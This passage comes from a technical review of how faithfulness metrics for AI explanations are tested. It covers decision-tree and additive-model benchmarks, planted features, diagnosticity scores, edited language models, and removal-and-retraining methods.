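Suppose the model outputs 1 (refuse) if an applicant has both missed payments (x₁) and high debt (x₂), and 0 otherwise. It ignores a short credit history (x₃). For an applicant with all three, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

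Suppose Infidelity is computed over three equally likely perturbations: removing x₁, removing x₂, and removing both. Each lowers the model's output by exactly 1. To predict the first two drops correctly, an attribution must give x₁ and x₂ a value of 1 each. It predicts the effect of removing both by adding these values, which gives 2 instead of 1. No attribution can therefore score a perfect 0. The lowest possible Infidelity is 1/9, which comes from giving each input 2/3, so that every prediction is off by 1/3.

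The table compares this attribution with four others. The Faithfulness Estimate removes one feature at a time, and Region Perturbation removes all three in order of importance.

| Attribution for (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Faithfulness Estimate | Infidelity | Region Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 2/3, 0), the best for Infidelity | 1 | **0.11** | 0.75 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0), Shapley values | 1 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
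| (1, 1, 0), leave-one-out | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| (3/16, 4/16, 0), weights from the tree's path | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0, 1), plainly wrong | −1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Region Perturbation reaches only 0.75 because its average includes the starting point, where the drop is zero. Faithfulness Correlation does the worst of the metrics if it removes features in pairs. Every pair contains x₁ or x₂, so every drop is 1, and the correlation is undefined because the drops don't vary.

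Every leaf of a decision tree has the same form as the rule in the example, since an image reaches the leaf only if it meets every condition on the path, such as one pixel being bright and another dark. Deeper trees have more conditions, and the benchmark's trees had no depth limit.

The fourth row follows the benchmark's recipe for the "perfect" explanation. Suppose all eight combinations of the three features are equally common in the training data and the tree splits on missed payments first. A quarter of all applicants are refused, so the variance of the output at the first split is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Among applicants with missed payments, half are refused, so the variance at the split on debt is 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16. The recipe therefore gives debt more weight than missed payments, although the two contribute equally to the refusal. If the tree split on debt first, the weights would swap.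 This imbalance lowers the Faithfulness Estimate by 0.03, arguably rightly.

Importance in the recipe could also mean how far the variance falls at each question, a common way to rate features in trees. The weights are then (1/16, 4/16, 0), and the Faithfulness Estimate is 0.69. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list Gini impurity as the trees' criterion, but that formula is for classes, and regression trees like theirs normally use variance. For outputs of 0 and 1, Gini impurity is twice the variance, so using it would double the earlier weights. That leaves the Faithfulness Estimate at 0.97 but cuts Infidelity from 0.51 to 0.22. Several reasonable versions of the true explanation therefore get quite different scores, even for one tiny tree whose reasoning nobody disputes.

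The same difficulty probably explains the enormous Infidelity values. The formula behind the image labels keeps them between −11/12 and 11/12, and a regression tree predicts averages of its training labels, so no removal can change the output by more than about 1.83. A blank explanation, which gives every pixel zero, predicts no change, so its error can't exceed that amount and its Infidelity under the published formula can't exceed 3.36. The supposedly perfect explanations averaged 5.99 and 86 million. Their predicted drops must have been far larger than any the trees could produce. This suggests a units problem, because Infidelity requires explanations in units of output per unit of brightness, and impurity isn't in those units.

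Mismatched signs can also lower the correlation even when the path is correct. Impurity is never negative, but blacking out a pixel can raise a tree's output as easily as lower it. If blacking out a pixel raises the output, that pixel has a positive weight but a negative drop.

Black backgrounds are another problem. If the tree's path tests a background pixel, the explanation marks that pixel as important, but blacking it out changes nothing because it is already black. Suppose a path tests ten pixels with equal weights, five of them in the background, and blacking out any one of the other five lowers the output by the same amount. The Faithfulness Estimate for the whole image is then about 0.71. This is not far from the published 0.775, though that may be a coincidence.

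Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop in scores on the textured images to out-of-distribution inputs, and they may well be right. Background pixels can't explain the drop, because blacking out part of a textured image almost always changes it. But the second experiment used different images, a different tree and different explanations from the first, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

A metric's scores also depend on its settings. The benchmark used the versions of the metrics in Quantus, a widely used software library. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) used the same library but replaced its random sets of pixels with patches. Because any choice of perturbations biases the score, the paper treats its results as holding only for that procedure. The benchmark's results likewise apply only to the one configuration of each metric that it tested.

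The benchmark shows that these scores are not percentages of fidelity. An explanation that lists exactly the pixels a model used can score 0.3 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so an auditor who rejects an explanation for such a score could easily be rejecting a correct one.

The benchmark scored only correct explanations, so it can't show whether the metrics are still useful for comparing explanations. In the loan example, every metric in the table ranks the plainly wrong attribution last, even though Infidelity and Region Perturbation never reach their supposed optimum. A more informative version of the tree experiment would have damaged the explanations step by step and checked whether the scores fell. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used heatmaps that overlap the known relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% to study how well people understand explanations. A graded series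 like this would work equally well for testing a metric.

### Additive models and hand-built networks

Models other than trees can also have known reasoning. Dembinsky and colleagues list 12 publications that check explanation methods against transparent models, including linear regressions, additive models and small neural networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. Most of this work tests explanation methods and assumes that the measure used to judge them is valid. It is still relevant to the metrics because it shows that the right attribution is hard to determine even when the model is fully known.

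An additive model computes its output as a sum of parts, each of which depends on only a few features, so the correct contributions can be taken directly from the sum. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) compared these known contributions with those from LIME, SHAP and three other methods. They generated 2,000 random formulas for the comparison and trained additive models, including additive neural networks, on real data.

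When part of a model depends on two features at once, there is no correct way to split its contribution between them. Carmichael and Scheirer's *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) therefore leaves such parts whole. Its matching procedure, MatchEffects, adds up the attributions of the features involved and compares the total with the part's contribution. For the loan rule, the part is "missed payments and high debt" and its contribution is 1. The Shapley values pass, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. So does (1, 0, 0), which gives missed payments all the credit. The attribution with the best Infidelity score fails, since its values add up to 4/3.

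Carmichael and Scheirer recognize that grouping features can make the check too easy. An explanation that credits the entire output to all the features together would match any model perfectly but give the user no information. So they also report how closely the explanation's groups match the model's, by dividing the number of features two groups share by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the loan example, an explanation that scores x₁ and x₂ separately gets 1/2 for each.

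They also object to an earlier benchmark that used gradients as the right answer. Suppose one part of a model is (x − 3)² and x is 1. The part adds 4 to the output, but its gradient there is −4, so a method that correctly reports the contribution would have the wrong sign according to the benchmark.

One of Carmichael and Scheirer's results tests a metric, the older kind that measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output. They ranked the explanation methods by this metric and by how far their explanations were from the known contributions, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 1.00 for a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, but only 0.20 for an additive model on a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO. Each comparison covers four or five methods, so the correlations are rough. Still, an explanation can clearly assign values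 to the wrong features even when those values add up to the right output.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrow from software engineering the practice of testing one small behaviour at a time. They built a set of neural networks by hand, each with a single mechanism, and paired each with artificial data. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another, as when a patient's normal temperature means little because she has just taken a fever drug. In another, the value zero is important. A heart rate of 0 should dominate a prediction of cardiac risk, but many explanation methods give any feature with the value 0 an attribution of 0.

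The second case can also mislead metrics that remove a feature by setting it to 0. A heart rate that is already 0 doesn't change, so the measured drop is zero however much the model relies on it. The correct attribution would then get a lower score, as it would for a black pixel on a black background.

A third network has some features that add the same amount to the score of every class. Such features can't affect the predicted probabilities, and Lee and colleagues penalise any method that gives them importance. The pixel that Wang and Wang altered in the handwritten digits also added the same amount to every class's score, but they counted an explanation as correct if it rated this pixel highest. Both positions are defensible, because the pixel raises the predicted class's score but leaves its probability unchanged. Even for a linear classifier, the right answer depends on whether the explanation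 is about the score or the probability.

Lee and colleagues provide correct attributions for networks that compute a plain AND or a plain OR, but mark the correct attribution as unavailable for logical formulas in general. They know the formula and every weight in the network, but have no agreed way to turn a formula such as "a and b, or not c" into one number per variable. For networks that compute these formulas, their default measure is Infidelity, which is itself a metric that needs testing.

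### Planted features

Another approach is to leave the model opaque and control the data. The researcher plants a feature that determines the label, trains an ordinary network, and treats the planted feature as the correct explanation. This works with any kind of network, but Hedström and colleagues warned that the network may have learned to use something else.

Suppose an analyst generates loan records in which only missed payments cause default, but debt rises with missed payments. A network trained on these records could rely on debt and predict just as well. A faithful explanation of that network would attribute its predictions to debt, and a benchmark based on how the records were generated would score that explanation as wrong. Lee and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, meaning that many different models can fit the same data. They point out that two popular benchmarks, XAI-Bench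 and OpenXAI, derive the correct attributions from the distribution of the data, which an imperfectly trained model may not match. The same doubt applies to the synthetic tables that Moustafa (2025) offers as an objective basis for judging explanations of single predictions, if the model being explained was trained on them.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues originally designed both sets of images in the image benchmark so that the shapes would be the known explanation, since the labels depend only on the shapes. *Assessing fidelity in xai post-hoc techniques* had used the textured set to compare explanation methods. But the trees that the group trained on these images tested single pixels all over the picture. Anyone who took the shapes as the right answer would have rejected an accurate explanation of the trees' reasoning.

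Planting a feature is a more convincing test if nothing else in the data predicts the label, because a network that beats chance must then be using at least part of the planted feature. Whether it uses all of the feature or only part matters in the most detailed study of this kind.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tested a fidelity metric against planted features. They generated series of 150 random values and added a pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend) at a random position in each one. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height (1 or 2) or only in its length (30 or 60 steps), so the four patterns gave eight datasets. They trained two standard networks on each dataset and explained the predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

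Each explanation got two scores. The degradation score is the average difference in the network's confidence between removing the most important steps first and removing the least important first. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The other score measures how well the highest attributions pick out the window that contains the pattern, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

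The overlap with the window was better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for the other class in six. Within a single class, the correlation between the two scores across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a series with a good degradation score was hardly more likely to have its window correctly marked.

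Baer and colleagues infer that explanation methods really work better for one class than for the other, because both scores differ between classes. That is hard to reconcile with the direction of the differences. If one score is better for the first class and the other is better for the second, at least one of them is measuring something besides explanation quality.

The degradation score could be the cause. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), by the same group, had found similar differences between classes on other datasets and traced them to biases that the classifiers had learned. If a network tends to assign any damaged series to the class with the taller pattern, damaging a series of that class won't reduce the network's confidence much, whichever steps the analyst removes. This is the catch-all problem again, with two classes. In the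 datasets with different lengths, the metric also removed 60 steps from one class and 30 from the other, which makes the classes harder to compare.

But the problem could equally be the planted window. On the series with level shifts of different lengths, both networks classified every test series correctly, but for the longer shifts, the attributions from Integrated Gradients overlapped with the window slightly less than random ones would (−0.10 for both networks). Baer and colleagues suggest that the attributions focus on the points where the level changes, and they acknowledge that a network may legitimately rely on such points instead of the whole window. The two edges are enough to tell a long shift from a short one. If a network relies on them, an explanation that marks only the edges would be faithful and still score badly for overlap.

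People often read a degradation score as showing whether an explanation has found the relevant part of the data. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that reading, but it is weaker evidence about whether the score measures fidelity to the network.

### Planted triggers and edited models

A researcher can tie the known answer more closely to the model by planting a behaviour in it and checking that it is there. XAI-Units uses a planted trigger in its text dataset and scores how much of the attribution falls on the trigger. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions from text, describes planted shortcuts as a ground truth for faithfulness. A shortcut might be a meaningless word that appears only in the training texts of one class. After training, the researcher can insert the word into new texts and see whether the prediction changes.

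Unlike most planted-feature benchmarks, this check shows that the model reacts to the trigger, not just that the trigger would have been useful. The model may still react to other features as well. When the trigger word appears in a glowing review that the model classes as positive, the word and the praise may both have contributed, so an explanation that divides the credit between them isn't necessarily wrong. The cleanest cases are texts in which the trigger overrides everything else, because the researcher then knows why the output with the trigger differs from the output without it.

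*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests metrics for explanations in ordinary prose by editing a fact stored in a large language model. An explanation consistent with the edited fact should then be more faithful than one based on the original. The metrics often did no better than chance at telling which was more faithful. This result doesn't apply directly to AOPC or Infidelity, which score attributions, but the method makes part of the correct answer known even though the model is otherwise opaque.

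We know an edited model's reasoning only to the extent that the edit worked as intended. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, points out that the labels in such tests of metrics are specific to a particular task and intervention, and don't provide a common ground truth. For example, a metric that detects edited facts may not detect a model's reliance on a stereotype.

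### From small known models to large networks

This evidence is useful to someone with a large network only if metrics behave similarly on that network. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explanation method that does badly on their additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which have more interactions between features, with more features involved in each. The same argument could be made about metrics that do badly on the additive models.

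Their own results suggest some caution, because the simpler model wasn't always easier to explain. On the credit data, LIME's distance from the known contributions was 0.95 for an additive model made of smooth curves and 0.19 for an additive neural network, where 0 means the contributions have the right proportions and 1 means they are unrelated to the true ones. LIME was also less accurate for the smooth-curve model on the other two tabular datasets. A failure on a transparent model can evidently come from a peculiarity of that model.

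A decision tree's output depends only on the pixels tested along the path an image takes through the tree, so blacking out most single pixels has no effect, but blacking out one on the path can make the output jump. A typical image network instead responds a little to almost every pixel, and also to the edges of any patch that someone paints over. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected real applications to give even worse scores than their black backgrounds did. That may be true for networks, but the tree results can't show how much worse the scores would be, and they can't rule out that some metrics would do better.

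Additive neural networks are a closer match to ordinary networks, because researchers train them on real data and can make each part as complicated as they like. But as a model becomes more like an ordinary network, more of its features interact and its parts merge, which leaves less to check an attribution against. Once a single part contains every feature, its known contribution is just the model's output, and any attribution with the right total passes. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise that most deep networks would have this effect on their test.

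Researchers can plant triggers and edits in the large network itself, which avoids that limit. The remaining assumption is narrower, namely that a metric that works on planted behaviour also works on behaviour the network learned in ordinary training. Planted behaviours tend to be simpler and more sharply defined than ordinary ones, so they are probably an easy test.

How a model is accessed can also change how a metric behaves. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports no known measurement of how such techniques work when a model returns only rounded probabilities, as commercial services often do. If the probabilities have two decimal places, removing a word that shifts the output by 0.002 will usually appear to have no effect. A metric that passed on a laboratory model with full precision could then fail on the same model behind a commercial interface.

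A bank can test a metric more easily than most users can, because its model uses a small table of features and it can train other models on the same records. It could train an additive network on its past loan applications, read off each feature's true contribution, and check whether its preferred metric ranks explanation methods by how close they come to those contributions. On the FICO data, SHAP's distance from the true contributions was 0.003 or less and LIME's was 0.19 or more, so a metric that ranked LIME above SHAP there would have failed an easy test. Passing would be some evidence for the metric, since the test would use the bank's own features and applicants. However, the test would leave out any interactions between features that the bank's real model has learned, and those interactions are presumably why a bank would choose a neural network over an additive model.

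## Tests with pairs of better and worse explanations

If we know which of two explanations of the same output is better, we can test a metric by checking whether it scores that explanation higher. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned this idea into a measure called diagnosticity. They wanted a way to settle conflicts between metrics. For a one-line film review, for example, they found that sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four, while another metric ranked it first.

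### How diagnosticity works

Let u and v be two explanations of the same output. Then:

Diagnosticity = the probability that the metric scores u as more faithful than v, given that u really is more faithful

A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and a metric that tosses a coin has 0.5.

To estimate diagnosticity, researchers need pairs in which u is more faithful than v, but they have no correct explanation to check this against. Chan and colleagues therefore use pairs in which u is very likely to be more faithful. They take u from an established explanation method, such as LIME, and create v by giving every word a random number between 0 and 1. They assume that u is more faithful because the method uses the model, while the random numbers are generated without it. Their estimate is the share of pairs in which the metric rates u as more faithful.

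The assumption may be wrong for some pairs. If ε is the share of such pairs, then:

Measured share = (1 − ε) × D + ε × E

Here D is how often the metric prefers u when u is more faithful, and E is how often it prefers u when u isn't. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the measured share can't differ from D by more than ε. If the measured share is 0.75 and ε is 0.05, D lies between 0.74 and 0.79. If ε is 0.3, D could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.

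The bound is therefore useful only if ε is small. Chan and colleagues assume that it is, but they don't measure it, and measuring it would require a way to tell which explanation is more faithful. They also assume in the proof that D is the same for these pairs as for pairs in general, although random numbers are probably easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation.

### Scores for six metrics

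Chan and colleagues used datasets of short film reviews (SST), longer film reviews (IMDB) and news articles sorted by topic (AG). They trained two classifiers on each, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). For every combination of dataset and classifier, they drew 8,000 pairs, picking one of six explanation methods at random for each pair. The six were LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of sensitivity maps and Integrated Gradients.

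The table gives each metric's diagnosticity, averaged over the three datasets, and the average number of model runs needed to score one explanation.

| Metric | What it measures | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative token | Whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words to delete, in order, before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
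| Sufficiency | Drop in probability when only the top words remain | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability without the top words | **76.7%** | **75.5%** | 5 |
| Correlation | Whether words with higher attributions cause larger drops when deleted | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the probability rises as words return in ascending order of importance | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |

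Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, although monotonicity had the highest diagnosticity in three of the six combinations of dataset and model. Comprehensiveness had the highest in the other three. The main argument against monotonicity is the amount of computation it needs, which is 193 model runs for the average IMDB review.

Even in the best result, which was for comprehensiveness with BERT, the metric did not score the established method's explanation higher than random numbers in almost a quarter of pairs. If those explanations really were better, the metric was wrong that often on an easy comparison. Such errors matter most to someone who has to judge a single explanation.

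The diagnosticity reported for the correlation metric is probably too high. Its formula is the same as the Faithfulness Estimate's, so leave-one-out always gets a perfect score if both delete words in the same way. Leave-one-out supplied about a sixth of the pairs, and the metric therefore ranked those pairs correctly almost automatically. Without them, its diagnosticity falls from 66.9% to about 60% for BERT and from 71.0% to about 65% for the CNN.

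### Scores below one half

The first metric in the table scores only 8.1% because most pairs tie, not because the random explanation usually scores higher. The metric's result is a yes or no, depending on whether deleting a single word changes the predicted class, and it rarely does. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the class changed for at most 14% of explanations, so in most pairs both explanations get a "no". Their procedure counts a success only when u scores strictly higher, so every tie counts as a failure.

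Suppose a metric rates the better explanation higher in 8 pairs out of 100, rates the worse one higher in 2, and ties in 90. Its published diagnosticity would be 0.08, though it was right in eight of the ten pairs it didn't tie. If each tie counted as half a success, as it would on average with a coin flip, the score would be 0.53. This metric is nearly useless for comparing two explanations, but it isn't misleading. A metric with 8 successes, 92 errors and no ties would be badly misleading and have the same published score. Researchers should therefore report successes, errors and ties separately.

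### Removing parts of words

Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency either delete a word or keep it, so, like AOPC, they don't take the size of its attribution into account. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead remove some of the numbers that a language model uses to represent each word. If a word has an attribution of 0.8, their version of comprehensiveness removes each of its numbers with probability 0.8, and their version of sufficiency keeps each with probability 0.8.

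They start from normalized forms of the two metrics, which divide by the drop in probability when every word is blank:

Normalized comprehensiveness = drop without the rationale / drop with a blank input

Normalized sufficiency = 1 − (drop with only the rationale / drop with a blank input)

Higher is better on both, and a negative drop in either numerator counts as zero.

Zhao and Aletras tested the metrics on SST, AG, Evidence Inference (abstracts about clinical trials) and MultiRC (a reading comprehension task). They used five explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. They paired every explanation with a random one.

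| Metric | SST | Evidence Inference | AG | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | **0.434** | 0.394 |
| With partial removal | **0.431** | **0.628** | **0.649** | 0.406 | **0.529** |
| Normalized sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | **0.385** | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| With partial removal | **0.467** | **0.560** | 0.294 | **0.527** | **0.462** |

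Partial removal raised the average for both metrics, but comprehensiveness got slightly worse on MultiRC and sufficiency got worse on AG. The paper's text swaps these two exceptions. On average, the better of the new metrics is only just above one half, and the other is still below it.

Ties may explain some of the low scores. If neither rationale's removal lowers the probability, both explanations get a comprehensiveness of zero, and the pair counts as a failure. Zhao and Aletras don't say how often this happened, so it is unclear how far below one half the metrics would score if each tie counted as half a success.

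In some of the failures, the random rationale really did matter more to the model. In one medical abstract, DeepLift's top words repeated the name of the drug and included fillers such as "from" and "in", while the random rationale was more varied. Deleting the random rationale affected the model's prediction slightly more, so it scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.853 against 0.813). On the shorter texts, diagnosticity also fell once the rationales passed a certain length. Zhao and Aletras explain that a long random selection contains enough information to be hard to outscore.

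The gap between the two studies is harder to explain. For BERT on SST, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 75.4% in Chan and colleagues' experiments, while its normalized form had 40.9% in the second study. Normalizing alone can't be the cause, because it divides the scores of both explanations by the same number. But the second study also counted negative drops as zero, and the two studies shared only one explanation method, Integrated Gradients. Diagnosticity evidently depends on much besides the metric, so a metric's value in one study is a poor guide to its value in another.

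Partial removal can also give perfect scores to an attribution that doesn't distinguish between words. If every word gets a 1, the new comprehensiveness removes all the words and the new sufficiency keeps them all. The published formulas don't prevent this, because they don't require the attributions to add up to a fixed total. In one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, Integrated Gradients rated the words of a news article almost equally, yet it scored 0.997 and 0.962 on the two metrics, while the random explanation scored 0.003 and 0.315. Some of the gain in diagnosticity may therefore come from the size of the attributions rather than their accuracy.

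### Why beating random numbers proves little

The bank is choosing between methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose explanations are probably much closer in quality than a real explanation and a random one. Suppose a metric measures fidelity with normally distributed error and scores a real explanation higher than a random one 75% of the time. If the difference in fidelity between two real explanations is a tenth as large, the metric will score the better one higher only about 53% of the time.

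A metric can also rank explanations above random ones without responding to anything specific to the model. On film reviews, a fixed list of emotional words would pick out "tedious" whether or not the classifier used it. Comprehensiveness would probably rank this list above random words, because most sentiment classifiers do react to such words. Similarly, the output of the edge detector that Tomsett and colleagues used on images did not depend on the model. Better controls would look like real explanations but belong to a different input or a different model. Barr and colleagues made controls of the first kind by shuffling correct explanations among inputs, and tests of a metric called F-Fidelity went further by degrading explanations in steps.

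Assuming that established methods are better than random also brings back part of the circularity of judging metrics by the methods they favour. Chan and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that these methods infer their explanations from the model's behaviour, but that doesn't guarantee that the explanations are better than random. An attribution that reversed every ranking from Integrated Gradients would also be based on the model's behaviour, and would probably be worse than random.

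In the earlier loan example, either missed payments or high debt was enough for a refusal, but leave-one-out attributed the refusal entirely to a short credit history. A random explanation would have a two-in-three chance of ranking one of the two decisive features first, so it would usually be the better explanation. The correlation metric would still score leave-one-out higher, and a diagnosticity test would count this mistake as a success. If many of a model's features are redundant in this way, ε could be large.

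A low score may reflect a poor metric or an unfaithful explanation method, and it isn't always clear which. DeepLift beat random explanations 56.1% of the time under the new version of comprehensiveness and 37.2% under the old one. Zhao and Aletras take this to mean that the two metrics give different results for how faithful DeepLift is. But the same percentages are also meant to rate the metrics, which assumes that DeepLift is more faithful than random.

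### Written explanations from edited models

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary prose. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates two requirements for such explanations. Explanatory faithfulness requires the text to reflect how the model reached its answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the text, so only explanatory faithfulness can apply when the model writes the explanation after answering.

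*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* uses edited models to get worse explanations in prose, where random numbers have no obvious equivalent because a string of random words isn't an explanation. Suppose the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. Researchers edit one copy of a language model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher, not a singer" should be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric passes if, applied to the first copy, it scores this explanation above "She is a lawyer, not a singer."

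The main experiments use in-context editing, which puts the new fact at the start of the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. They cover four tasks:

- In fact-checking, the model answers yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- In the analogy task, it completes comparisons such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". The edit changes some countries' capitals, so that the model has to rely on Paris being a city in France instead of its capital.
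- In object counting, the edit moves items between categories without changing the total. If a countertop becomes a fruit and a grape becomes furniture, the number of fruits stays the same.
- In multi-hop reasoning, the model combines several facts, one of which the researchers have changed.

For the main results, the researchers supplied the explanations instead of prompting the edited models for them. When they did prompt the models, the explanations in the analogy and counting tasks often did not mention the edit.

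They tested three metrics for explanations given after the answer. Counterfactual Edits inserts a random word into the question and counts an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word. Simulatability measures how much the explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer. CC-SHAP computes SHAP values for the answer and for the explanation, then checks whether both rely on the same parts of the input. The table gives diagnosticity first for Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters), then for Gemma-2 (9 billion).

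| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.554, 0.540 | 0.345, 0.898 | 0.551, 0.466 | 0.475, 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013, 0.077 | 0.008, 0.007 | 0.011, 0.011 | 0.005, 0.020 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

CC-SHAP mostly scores close to chance. Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits score at or near zero, and ties probably explain nearly all of these results. In Counterfactual Edits, inserting a word into the question has the same effect on the answer whichever explanation the researchers supply, and an explanation written in advance won't mention a randomly chosen word. The test therefore gives both explanations the same result, and its zeros follow from its design. Simulatability has a similar problem, because both explanations support the same answer and so help the second model about equally.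 The low scores show that these metrics can't separate such pairs, not that they rank the unfaithful explanation higher.

The study also concludes that continuous scores are more diagnostic than yes-or-no verdicts. On fact-checking, one metric for explanations that precede the answer rose from 0.008 to 0.824 when it used the size of the change in the model's output. Here too, much of the gain must come from breaking ties.

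### Whether the edit changes the reasoning

This design avoids the circularity of the random pairs because it doesn't assume that any explanation method is good. It still assumes that the edit gave the model the intended reason for its answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* checks this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. The faithful explanation should have a lower perplexity under the edited model than the unfaithful one.

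It did so nearly every time on fact-checking but less than half the time on the analogy task, probably because the edits there contradicted well-known facts about capitals. The analogy scores are therefore hard to interpret. If the researchers had labelled every pair the wrong way round, correcting the labels would change Qwen's CC-SHAP score from 0.345 to 0.655 and Gemma's from 0.898 to 0.102.

Passing the perplexity check isn't strong evidence either. With in-context editing, the prompt contains the statement that Rihanna is a researcher, so the model will assign low perplexity to a sentence that repeats it, even if the statement didn't affect the answer. A better test for fact-checking is whether the answer changes from yes to no after the edit. That would show that the edit caused the answer, though perhaps not in the way the explanation describes. This test can't be used for object counting,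 because the correct answer is the same before and after the edit.

The researchers also repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, which writes new facts into a model's weights. They report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the metrics' scores under the two editing methods and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits score near zero under both methods, which is enough to produce a high correlation regardless of the other metrics' scores. Without these two metrics, the published scores give a correlation of −0.37 for fact-checking and 0.15 for object counting. The correlation stays high (0.89) only for the analogy task, whose edits were the least reliable. The choice of editing method therefore seems to matter a lot for the metrics that can distinguish between the explanations.

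### Two metrics for written explanations

The two metrics that often disagreed in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, from August 2026, also score written explanations. The first averages three scores. One is the share of questions about the explanation that the model can answer from it. Another is whether the model changes its answer after reading a version of the explanation rewritten to support a different answer. The third is whether the model detects that information is missing when the key words are blacked out. The second metric edits the explanation as little as possible to support a chosen alternative answer, and counts the original as faithful if the model then switches to that answer.

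So the second metric is very similar to one of the three parts of the first, but their verdicts differed for 50.4% of explanations, averaged over six datasets and four models. On mathematics problems, the first metric was more lenient in 119 of the 129 disagreements per model. On questions about causation, the second was more lenient in 70 of 102.

The cut-off may account for some of the disagreement. The first metric returns a continuous score, and in the study an explanation counts as faithful if its score is at or above the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. This should select about a quarter of explanations, but on the mathematics problems it selected at least 158 of Mistral-7B's 250, presumably because many scored exactly at the threshold. A different rule for ties could change the rate of disagreement considerably.

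The second metric also may not measure explanatory faithfulness. It tests whether the model will follow an altered explanation, not whether the original described how the model got its answer. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, answers 42 and correctly describes the steps. Someone then edits the explanation to support 43. A model that checks the sum will still answer 42, and its original explanation will count as unfaithful. This may explain why so many explanations of mathematics problems passed the first metric but failed the second.

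The study has no pairs in which one explanation is known to be better, so it can't show which metric is right when they disagree. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* has such pairs but tested neither of these metrics. Its fact-checking task would be the best one for testing them, since the edits in that task were the most reliable.

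## Experiments that change how features are removed, and attempts to inflate scores

When a metric removes features, the model's output may fall because the altered input is unlike the training data, as a photograph with most of its pixels painted grey would be, rather than because the missing features held information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspected that the same effect was behind their low scores on textured backgrounds.

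Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual statement of the problem is too weak. They say there is no doubt that a particular trained model's output fell because the analyst replaced the features. A model that coped better with missing features would be a different model.

Hase and colleagues argue that the main problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a model's response to unfamiliar inputs also depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. They give the example of a classifier trained on single words labelled positive or negative. If an analyst scores an explanation by replacing the word with a blank token that never appeared in training, the score depends on an output that no training example shaped.

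On this view, the confound doesn't matter if a bank claims only that replacing two values would lower the predicted risk, but it does matter if the bank says the model learned to base its predictions on those values.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) as a remedy. The analyst computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the explanation method found the important pixels, the new networks should be much less accurate.

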